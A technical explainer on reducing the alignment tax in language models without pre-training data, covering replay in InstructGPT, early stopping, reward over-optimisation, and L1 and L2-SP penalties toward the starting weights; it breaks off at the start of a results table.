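# Reducing the alignment tax without pre-training data: early stopping, penalties on weight change, and LoRA

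## What is the alignment tax, and why reduce it without pre-training data?

The alignment tax is the decline in a language model's existing abilities when it is trained to behave as people prefer. A model may become more helpful and less offensive in conversation while getting worse at translating French, answering questions about a passage or solving school maths problems. One well-tried remedy is to mix some of the model's original training text back in. Most people who fine-tune models do not have that text, so researchers have looked for remedies that need only the model itself. Those covered here are stopping training early, penalising movement of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) away from their starting values, and low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which restricts the form of changes to the weights.

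### From raw text to RLHF

Training a large language model starts with pre-training, which adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. This gives the model a wide range of abilities, including translation and question answering. But a pre-trained model continues the text it is given, and does not reliably do what a user asks.

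The usual fix has three further steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied them to OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce good responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The second was to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a single score, using contractors' rankings of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the training loss for each pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred response, r_l is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

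The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The starting checkpoint, θ0, contains the model's weights after supervised fine-tuning and before RLHF, and θ denotes the weights after RLHF.

Researchers measure how far θ's behaviour has moved from θ0's with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If θ0 gives two possible replies a probability of 0.5 each, and θ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of θ from θ0 is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero when the probabilities have not changed.

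The RLHF step comes in several versions:

- Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RSF) samples several responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, sampled 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, trained on the 2,048 winners, and then repeated the round from the new model.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, makes high-reward responses more probable while limiting the size of each update. Engineers usually also subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that a response earns less the more its probability has grown since θ0.
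- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It takes a fixed set of preference pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against θ0.

None of these objectives contains a term for translation or arithmetic. A neural network stores its skills in overlapping sets of weights, so an update that raises reward can damage an older skill in ways the training loss doesn't measure. Losing earlier abilities during new training is called catastrophic forgetting, and Lin and colleagues treat the alignment tax as a case of it.

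### Defining the tax

The definition used from here on is a subtraction. Give the model a set of benchmarks before RLHF and again afterwards, average the scores each time, and take the difference:

alignment tax = C(θ0) − C(θ)

where C is the average score. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use this formula under the name of catastrophic forgetting. A positive number means that training has cost the model something. The average can hide a good deal, since a gain on one benchmark cancels a loss on another, and for that reason most studies also report the benchmarks singly or in groups.

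Writers on AI safety also use the phrase more broadly, for anything sacrificed to make an AI system safe. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses it more narrowly, for the loss of variety in a model's responses as training concentrates probability on the few that score best. This differs from the quantity defined above, because a model can lose variety and keep its benchmark scores.

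The term was in print by 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* of a "general concern" that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance. Their wording suggests the worry was already familiar, and they do not claim to have coined the term. They tested the effect of a long prompt, not RLHF, by comparing their models' scores with and without it. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (weights) did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size.

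That paper warns that stronger interventions than a prompt might well reduce performance more. It also reports that changing the format of the Lambada questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did. A fall in a benchmark score therefore does not prove that the model has lost the underlying ability. Some of the fall may come from a change in how the model interprets the question or formats its answer.

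### InstructGPT and the first remedy

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues published the measurement that made the problem well known. After RLHF with PPO, their models scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description; and French-to-English translation. GPT-3 is the model before supervised fine-tuning, so these drops include any effects of that stage and are not strictly a difference between θ0 and θ.

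Ouyang and colleagues took the lower scores on benchmarks such as SQuAD seriously because people have a motive to use an unaligned model if the aligned one is worse at tasks they care about. A technique with a high alignment tax may therefore never be adopted. They were concerned even though contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and classification and question answering, which most public benchmarks test, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

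Their remedy, PPO-ptx, is a form of experience replay, which means mixing samples of old training data into new training. Write p for the probabilities that the current model gives and p0 for those of the supervised model. Training then maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / p0(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log p(z) ]

In the first part, x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the current model, and r is its reward. The term with β is the KL penalty. In the second part, z is text from GPT-3's pre-training data, and the term grows as the model gives that text a higher probability. Plain PPO sets γ to zero. When γ is above zero, training optimizes both parts together, so if an update raises the reward but makes the model worse at predicting pre-training text, the drop in the second part offsets the gain in the first.

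The team used a lot of pre-training data. There were eight times as many pre-training examples as reinforcement learning episodes, or about two million examples for 256,000 episodes, and the team multiplied the gradients from those examples by 27.8. They had also put 10% pre-training data into the supervised fine-tuning that produced the starting model for these runs.

PPO-ptx reduced the performance drops on all the datasets and recovered much of the loss overall. The model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Alignment, as measured by contractors' preferences, hardly changed, apart from a slight drop for the larger models on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. A stronger KL penalty, which needs no pre-training data, did worse in the same tests.

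### Does the tax persist in newer models?

The 2025 survey still names the trade-off between safety and capability as the main unresolved challenge in alignment, but the evidence it cites for regressions is again InstructGPT, an old model whose tax might have been a feature of early, clumsy RLHF. Kim and colleagues tested two newer open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from 2024. They trained each with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference pairs from 2022, using its roughly 44,000 pairs about helpfulness and its roughly 43,000 about harmlessness in separate runs. The training could change every weight. Scores changed as follows, in percentage points:

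| Benchmark | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −2.56 | −3.12 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −9.87 | −6.43 | −5.99 | −2.84 |
| ARC-Challenge (reasoning) | −2.05 | −3.76 | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| HumanEval (code) | −3.66 | −5.48 | −4.88 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K (maths) | −8.64 | −8.34 | −0.23 | −3.34 |
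| Average | −5.35 | −5.42 | −2.31 | −1.49 |

So the tax is still there, and it affects abilities that chatbot users would notice. The largest loss was in maths in both harmlessness runs and in following instructions in both helpfulness runs. The second result is odd, because helpfulness training is meant to make a model more helpful. Small differences in the code column deserve little weight, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and each is worth 0.6 points.

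Llama's alignment tax was more than twice Qwen's for both helpfulness and harmlessness, though the two models' alignment improved by similar amounts. Kim and colleagues measured alignment as the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. That share rose by 3.76 points for Llama and 3.33 for Qwen on helpfulness, and by 8.67 and 8.06 on harmlessness. The size of the tax therefore depends on more than the amount of alignment achieved.

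The tax seems to depend heavily on the amount of training. When the team trained on a random 5% of the pairs, Llama's tax on helpfulness fell from 5.35 points to 2.09, and it kept 3.16 points of the gain. At their batch size, that means roughly 50 weight updates instead of about 1,000. The trade-off was worse for Qwen on harmlessness, where the tax halved, from 1.49 to 0.70, but the gain dropped from 8.06 to 3.46.

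Choosing the 5% carefully worked even better. Kim and colleagues propose dropping pairs in which the model already strongly favors one response, pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, and pairs whose vocabulary resembles that of general-ability datasets. This brought the tax below one point in all four runs, and the gains matched or beat those from the full data. The method needs no pre-training text, but it needs a sample of the kind of task one wants to protect.

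The losses in the table may not be typical of alignment training. Both models had already been through their makers' own post-training, which went beyond supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment measures the loss from a further round. The preference pairs are also older than the models, and some of the loss may come from pulling a 2024 model toward responses from 2022. The training was fairly forceful, and a gentler run might have caused smaller losses. Kim and colleagues made three passes through the data. When Lin and colleagues ran DPO on a smaller model, they chose a learning rate (the size of each step) one fifth as large and found the best validation loss after one pass.

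The results also don't cover the strongest systems of 2026. The experiments need access to the weights, which rules out closed models, and a company that trains a closed model can mix in its own pre-training data. The table does show that someone who downloads a capable open model and trains it on a standard preference dataset, without precautions, can expect it to lose several points on tasks it did well.

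### Why replay is often out of reach

That person is also the least able to use OpenAI's remedy, because developers of open-weight models commonly publish the weights but not the training text. Text from the open web might serve as a substitute, but nobody outside the company can check how closely it matches the original mixture. Lin and colleagues chose their main model, OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pre-training data are public, which let them test replay.

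Replay also takes more computation. In their heaviest setting, they added four tokens of old text for every token of alignment data. With 400 million tokens of alignment data, that means 1.6 billion tokens of replay and 2 billion in total, five times as much text as fine-tuning on the alignment data alone. Replay also requires storing the old data, sampling it and mixing it with the new data.

The third difficulty is that a sample of pre-training data small enough to be practical may contain very little of the text that supports any particular ability. Earlier work on forgetting mostly dealt with a short sequence of tasks of similar size, where keeping, say, a tenth of the old examples is practical and represents the old task well. Pre-training data is vast, and it supports many abilities worth protecting, with no list of what they are.

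Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing replay with model averaging, which interpolates between the weights of θ0 and θ after training and uses no pre-training data. They drew the replay data at random from the 1.2 trillion tokens used to pre-train OpenLLaMA-3B, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of the alignment data. They measured how much ability each method retained for the reward it reached, using reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation from French. Replay did better on reading comprehension, and model averaging did better on the other two.

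Their explanation is that the sample covered too little of the pre-training data. They give the share as about 0.01% in one place and about 0.03% in another. Neither fits the largest setting, where 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion is about 0.13%. The second figure looks like the share for 400 million tokens, before the multiplication by four. Coverage was therefore several times higher than the paper suggests, but even 0.13% is only one token in every 750, so the correction does not make the case for replay.

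The explanation is a conjecture, and it fits replay's loss on French better than its loss on common sense. French text is presumably scarce in a random sample of a mostly English corpus, but everyday common sense is not. Replay may also have lost partly because too little of it was used. Lin and colleagues set its strength only through the proportion of old data, whereas OpenAI used a larger proportion and also multiplied the gradients from that data by nearly 28. Model averaging was also hard to beat, and it outperformed almost every other method in Lin and colleagues' paper. The result shows that having the pre-training data doesn't guarantee the best outcome, but it doesn't show that early stopping, a penalty on weight change or LoRA would have beaten replay.

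Early stopping, penalties on weight change, and LoRA mainly need the weights θ0, which are always available because RLHF starts from them. These weights already contain the abilities learned from the missing pre-training text, so each method uses them in place of that text and limits how far, or in how many directions, the model can move away from them. Unlike replay, which checks the model against old text at every update, these limits don't test whether the model has kept its abilities. They protect an ability only to the extent that keeping the weights close to θ0, or restricting their change to a few directions, also preserves the behaviour that depends on them.

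## How does early stopping limit forgetting, and what does it give up?

Early stopping means ending alignment training before the reward has stopped rising, or going back afterwards to a copy of the model saved along the way. It leaves the training objective alone and only shortens the run. Each update moves the weights a small distance:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t g_t

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, and g_t is the direction that the optimiser computes from the current batch. After T updates, the distance between the weights and θ0 is at most the combined length of the T steps, so a shorter run has a smaller maximum. The real distance is normally well below that maximum, because later steps partly undo earlier ones. An earlier checkpoint is usually closer to θ0 than a later one, but the reverse could happen.

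The model's behaviour also drifts from that of the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tracked the KL divergence between the two during PPO. It rose almost continuously, and without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A checkpoint from halfway through such a run would therefore have about a quarter of the final KL divergence.

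### Stopping rules

The crudest rule is to stop after a fixed number of steps, usually chosen from earlier runs. This requires no measurements during training, but the number may not carry over to another model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites work by Springer and colleagues (2025) in which longer pre-training made models forget more when fine-tuned. A step count that was safe for one model may therefore be too high for a successor pre-trained on more text.

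Under a KL budget, training stops when the KL divergence from θ0 reaches a chosen value. Measuring the divergence requires a copy of θ0 and some prompts, but no labels or benchmarks, and PPO with a KL penalty already computes it. The rule makes sense if KL divergence tracks forgetting, and the evidence for that is fair but mixed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured KL divergence on the new task's prompts and fitted a curve relating it to forgetting. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and in its supervised runs a larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

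Engineers would also have to set the budget separately for each algorithm. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which is the selection step of RSF without the fine-tuning. They found that PPO increased KL divergence far more in improving the reward, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods.

The third option is to watch the reward on prompts kept out of training and stop when it levels off. This requires a reward model or, for DPO, a set of unseen preference pairs. Held-out measures can disagree. Lin and colleagues kept their DPO checkpoint from the end of the first pass through the training data, where the loss on unseen pairs was lowest, although the reward of the model's own responses was slightly higher after half a pass. Choosing by reward would have halved the number of updates. Their explanation for the disagreement is that DPO's loss measures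 how well the model tells good responses from bad ones, which matches the quality of its own responses only if training solves the optimisation problem exactly.

Stopping at the best validation score on the new task protects against over-fitting to that task, but the score doesn't measure old abilities, and a model can forget a great deal before it over-fits. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) selected every model's checkpoint by this score. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the selected checkpoint of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had lost an average of 9.6 points on four general benchmarks.

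The remaining rule is to run a set of benchmarks on each checkpoint and stop training when the scores have fallen by more than is acceptable. This is the only rule that measures the alignment tax directly, but it requires test sets, computing time at every checkpoint and a decision about which abilities matter.

### Reward and abilities during a run

Choosing when to stop is hard because abilities don't all decline together. Lin and colleagues plotted reward against benchmark scores during RSF training on OpenLLaMA-3B. As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension kept falling, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later.

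No single stopping point suits all three abilities, and averaging their scores would hide this conflict. For translation and reading comprehension, the alignment tax grows throughout training as reward rises, so any checkpoint after θ0 is a compromise. Common sense accuracy rises in the early rounds, so someone who cared only about that ability would train until accuracy peaked. The rise may occur because early training makes the model better at answering multiple-choice questions before it causes much forgetting, but Lin and colleagues don't test this.

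The same conflict appears on individual questions. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li and colleagues, 2025), as summarised in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), reports that fine-tuned models often lose solutions they produced earlier. So any checkpoint one keeps will probably fail on some problems that another checkpoint solved.

### Reward over-optimisation

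The reward in such plots is a reward model's score, which is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. If training continues for long enough, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse, which is called over-optimisation. So although the trajectory shows early stopping giving up reward to keep ability, a lower reward does not always mean worse responses.

Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO, with no KL penalty, to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to score well under a proxy, and checked its responses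 with the gold model.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the results:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward gained since the start, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Roughly, α sets how much real improvement each unit of distance brings, and β sets how quickly that improvement wears off. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at

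d* = e^(α/β − 1)

This is the peak, and the gold reward there is βd*. If a run stops at x times the peak distance, its gold reward is x(1 − ln x) times the maximum, whatever the values of α and β:

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gold reward, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% |

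Past the peak, stopping earlier gives a higher true reward and moves the model less. Before the peak, stopping earlier gives up some true reward, but only a little at first, since half the distance keeps 85% of the gain. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the first column is also roughly the fraction of the training time. Stopping at half the ideal time therefore loses less true reward than stopping at twice the ideal time. The top row is the least reliable, since Gao and colleagues think the formula probably fails close to the start.

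Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n sampling, did about as well. On that curve, half the peak distance keeps 75% of the gain and twice the peak distance loses all of it.

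The peak is hard to find in a real run because the proxy's score gives no sign of it. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller β, which puts the peak later and higher. The size of the language model mattered little, though the evidence is limited to two models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, that peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More preference data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset. A team therefore can't calculate its stopping point from the number of comparisons it has collected. It needs fresh human judgements, or at least a second reward model trained on different data.

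In this experiment, the gold model and the proxies share an architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to real feedback because the reward models may be correlated. The curves also track only reward, so the peak does not show when forgetting starts. The model could already be much worse at translation and reading comprehension by the time reward peaks.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in runs with a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and a proxy of the same size. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but left the gold reward unchanged. A stronger penalty made the run level off sooner, at a KL divergence and gold reward that an unpenalised run had also passed through. They describe the effect on the gold reward as "akin to early stopping".

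They add that the result may be very sensitive to the training settings. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found in more than 20 PPO runs that with a penalty coefficient below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than with a coefficient of 0.05. In their setup, the penalty also kept training stable, which early stopping can't do.

### Can early stopping avoid forgetting?

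*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, January 2024) seems to say that early stopping can't limit forgetting. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model separately on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on the text of 100 news articles that appeared after the model's training. Each run lasted 260 steps and used LoRA, with ranks from 8 to 256 to vary the number of trained weights.

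He measured forgetting on encyclopaedia text, as the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's. This rises as the fine-tuned model gives less probability to the tokens that the original would predict. He didn't use benchmark accuracy because it can hide changes. In a preliminary test, 200 steps of fine-tuning on OpenOrca lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions.

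Forgetting turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the loss on the new data:

- OpenOrca: forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss
- News: forgetting = 3.13 − 1.06 × fine-tuning loss

The lines explain about 95% and 97% of the variation. Every reduction of 0.1 in the fine-tuning loss came with a rise of about 0.17 in forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news articles, and it made little difference whether the model got there through more steps or more trained weights. A second formula predicts forgetting directly from the number of trained weights P and the number of steps N:

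forgetting = s − c[(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The letters other than P and N are fitted constants, and α and β here are unrelated to those in the reward formula. With the OpenOrca constants and 20 million trained weights, forgetting rises by about 0.08 in the second quarter of the run (steps 60 to 120) and by about 0.05 in the entire second half (steps 120 to 240).

Kalajdzievski concludes in his abstract that forgetting "cannot be avoided through early stopping", but his claim in the body of the paper is narrower: a model can't reach a given loss on the new data with less forgetting by stopping early. This is compatible with the trajectory from Lin and colleagues, because stopping early does reduce forgetting, but the model gives up some of what it would have learned. It is also compatible with the reward peak. Kalajdzievski looked only at training before over-fitting, reasoning that people stop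 there in practice, so his data leave out the stage where further training brings no benefit and an earlier stop can preserve abilities without giving up any learning.

In an appendix, Kalajdzievski tested the line on other ways of fine-tuning. Across these, it explained only about 19% of the variation, while the formula with P and N explained 87%. The line held up for LoRA at very high ranks and for full fine-tuning, but it underestimated forgetting for a method that trained only the top three layers and for one that trained a very small number of added weights. Two models can therefore reach the same loss on the new data and forget different amounts.

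Later studies also find that forgetting grows predictably. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures forgetting as the increase in loss on pre-training text, and fits a law that predicts it from model size, the number of fine-tuning tokens and the share of pre-training data mixed in. Runs with at most 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens were enough to predict forgetting in larger models trained on up to 30 million tokens. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect supervised training to erase old behaviour. In its simplified model, probability is split between an old behaviour and a new one, and training uses only new examples. Any probability still on the old behaviour raises the loss, so training keeps reducing it, and none remains at the optimum. In that setting,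 stopping early preserves some of the old behaviour only because training hasn't reached the optimum.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning. As the reinforcement learning models improved at the new task, their scores on older benchmarks hardly changed, while supervised models with similar gains forgot substantially more. But the reward in these experiments only checked whether the answer was right. RLHF uses a learned reward model, and both InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA-3B lost abilities under it, so this result doesn't show that RLHF can do without early stopping.

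The most direct challenge to Kalajdzievski's conclusion comes from changing the size of the steps. Prashant and colleagues prove, under some standard assumptions, that the forgetting in one step is at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where η is the learning rate, L is the current training loss, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With a constant learning rate, this limit is highest at the beginning, when the loss is high. That is awkward for early stopping, which removes the steps at the end. The limit is only an upper bound, and they don't claim that actual forgetting comes close to it, but they built a schedule on it called FINCH, which sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to √L. The model takes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones later.

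FINCH was tested by teaching models facts about 200 invented authors. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B went from 53.5% to 83.5% on questions about the authors, but its average on the general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points. With FINCH, it reached 83.3% and its benchmark average rose by 0.1 points. Llama-3-8B lost 9.0 points on the benchmarks with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2 with FINCH, again with similar accuracy on the new facts. A uniformly small learning rate also reduced forgetting, but Qwen3-4B then got only 65.8% of the author questions right.

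So the amount of forgetting at a given level of success isn't fixed, and when to take large steps may matter more than when to stop. These were supervised runs on new facts, so someone would need to repeat them with a reward model before relying on the schedule for RLHF. The schedule can also be combined with early stopping.

### What early stopping costs

Early stopping mainly gives up the alignment that the rest of the run would have added. The amount depends on the model and the data. In Kim and colleagues' runs on 5% of the preference pairs, the shorter training reduced Llama's helpfulness gain only a little but reduced Qwen's harmlessness gain by over half. However, those were complete short runs, not checkpoints from a long one.

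Early stopping also requires saving and testing checkpoints. Each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, or more if the team wants to resume training from it, and the team has to run every benchmark on each one. In return, a single run provides a range of trade-offs, whereas trying another penalty strength or LoRA rank means training again. Checkpoints can also help a team recover when training fails. Lin and colleagues saved their PPO model at every iteration, and when training collapsed they restarted from three iterations earlier, which eventually gave them a much higher reward.

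The effect of stopping after a given number of steps depends on the learning rate schedule. Many runs use cosine decay, in which the learning rate falls slowly at first, then faster, and flattens out near zero. If it starts at its maximum and ends at zero, the first half of the steps accounts for about 82% of the learning rate summed over the run. Stopping halfway therefore removes half the updates but only around 18% of the potential weight movement. It also skips the small final steps that let the weights settle, so a new run planned at half the length may give a better model than a longer run stopped halfway.

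Early stopping can't keep the updates that improved helpfulness and drop those that damaged translation. It also doesn't protect an ability that nobody tests. Kalajdzievski gave his models 50 harmful requests and read the responses. The original Llama 2 chat model refused 32 of them, but it refused only 24 after training on the news articles and 16 after training on OpenOrca. OpenOrca had barely changed the ARC-Challenge score in his preliminary test, so a team using that score to decide when to stop would have had no reason to stop before half of the refusals were gone.

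## How do L1 and L2 penalties hold the weights near the starting checkpoint?

Early stopping limits how long the weights can move. A penalty toward the start lets training run to its end but subtracts from the reward a term that grows as the weights leave θ0:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − λ D(θ, θ0)

Training maximises J, where D measures the distance between the current weights and the starting checkpoint θ0, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary RLHF, while a very large λ keeps the model close to θ0.

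The penalty needs a minus sign because the objective is maximised. Lin and colleagues print a plus sign, which would reward the model for moving away from θ0. The error seems confined to the formula, because in their experiments they added the penalty to the loss in RSF's fine-tuning step. A plus sign is correct there, since training minimises the loss.

### How hard each penalty pulls

Let dᵢ be the distance that weight i has moved from its starting value, with a plus or minus sign for direction, and let ‖d‖ be the square root of the sum of all the dᵢ². The pull on a weight is the slope of the penalty with respect to that weight, directed back toward the start. It depends on the choice of D:

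- **Squared L2**, D = ½‖d‖², pulls weight i back with force λ|dᵢ|. Doubling the displacement doubles the pull, and a weight that has barely moved feels almost none.
- **Unsquared L2**, D = ‖d‖, pulls weight i back with force λ|dᵢ|/‖d‖. Taken together, these pulls have a total length of λ however far the model has moved. Weights that have moved further take a larger share.
- **L1**, D = Σ|dᵢ|, pulls every displaced weight back with the same force, λ. A weight still at its starting value stays there unless the reward pushes on it with a force greater than λ.

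A model with three weights shows the difference. Suppose that reward alone would move them by +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6, and that the reward falls by half the squared distance from that point. Then ‖d‖ at the point of highest reward is 0.7. With λ = 0.35, the pulls at that point and the final displacements are:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement without a penalty | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.60 |
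| Pull there, squared L2 | −0.07 | +0.105 | −0.21 |
| Pull there, unsquared L2 | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Pull there, L1 | −0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Final displacement, squared L2 | +0.15 | −0.22 | +0.44 |
| Final displacement, unsquared L2 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| Final displacement, L1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

Squared L2 shrinks all three displacements by about a quarter, and unsquared L2 halves them. L1 reduces each by 0.35, stopping at zero, so two of the three weights end at their starting values. In a large model, where reward pushes only weakly on most weights, L1 should leave many of them unchanged and concentrate the update in the rest.

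Unsquared L2 can also hold weights exactly at their starting values, but only all of them at once. In the example, this happens when λ reaches 0.7. Squared L2 never holds them exactly there, because its pull shrinks to zero as a weight nears its starting value. The two forms are easy to confuse. Lin and colleagues' formula has no square, although the earlier work they cite for it uses one.

### Weight decay has a different target

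Weight decay, a standard part of neural network training, looks almost the same as the squared L2 penalty toward the start, but it penalises ½‖θ‖², the size of the weights, and so pulls them toward zero. If a weight has moved from 1.0 to 1.2, squared L2 toward the start pulls it back with force 0.2λ, and the pull disappears at 1.0. Weight decay pulls with force 1.2λ and keeps pulling below 1.0. It also moves weights that alignment training would not have changed, so it can cause the drift that a penalty toward the start is meant to prevent.

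*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that adding weight decay at every stage of fine-tuning made an image-reconstruction network forget more. An engineer who turns up the "weight decay" setting in a training library to protect old abilities may therefore cause more forgetting.

### How Adam changes the penalty

The pulls calculated above apply to plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull by this estimate too.

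Suppose two weights have each moved by 0.2 and λ is 0.1, so squared L2 adds 0.02 to both gradients, and the optimizer divides each gradient by its usual size. If the first weight's gradient is usually around 1, the penalty contributes 0.02 to its step, before multiplication by the learning rate. If the second weight's gradient is usually around 0.1, the penalty contributes 0.2. The penalty is therefore ten times stronger on the second weight, though both have moved equally far, and it is weakest on the weights with the largest reward gradients.

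Raising λ doesn't fully solve this, because the penalty's own gradient also enters the running estimate. Once the penalty dominates a weight's gradient, doubling λ doubles both the gradient and the divisor, so the step hardly changes. Squared L2 then behaves more like L1, with a pull of roughly constant size.

Decoupling avoids the problem by leaving the penalty out of the loss and applying it directly to the weights:

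θ ← θ − ηu − ηλ(θ − θ0)

Here η is the learning rate and u is the step that Adam computes from the alignment loss alone. Every weight now loses the same fraction, ηλ, of its displacement at each update. AdamW applies ordinary weight decay the same way, with zero in place of θ0, so the code change is small.

A decoupled penalty needs a surprisingly large λ to have much effect. The entries of u rarely go far above 1, so with a constant learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move by at most about 0.01 in 1,000 updates. Setting λ to 10 lowers that maximum by only 5%, and setting it to 100 lowers it by 37%. A value of λ that worked inside the loss is therefore little help in choosing one for the decoupled form.

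Both penalties require keeping a copy of θ0 in memory throughout training, which takes two bytes per weight. Full fine-tuning with Adam commonly uses about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running estimates, so the copy increases memory use by about an eighth. PPO with a KL penalty and DPO usually keep θ0 loaded anyway, but RSF does not.

### L2-SP

The squared penalty is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) introduced the name in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. They worked on image classifiers and wanted better accuracy on small new datasets, rather than to prevent forgetting for its own sake. They argued that if a pre-trained network is a good place to start training, it is also better to penalize distance from its weights than distance from zero.

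Li and colleagues trace the idea back to Stein shrinkage, a statistical method that pulls estimates toward a chosen value, and mention a 2017 study that found a similar penalty helpful in machine translation.

They started from ResNet networks pre-trained either on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, or on Places 365, a collection of scenes. Each new task needed a new output layer, which has no starting value worth preserving, so they applied ordinary weight decay to that layer and L2-SP to everything else. They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation on the new task and then ran the best setting five times. To measure forgetting, they put the original output layer back and tested the network on its old task:

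| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Old-task change, weight decay | Old-task change, L2-SP |
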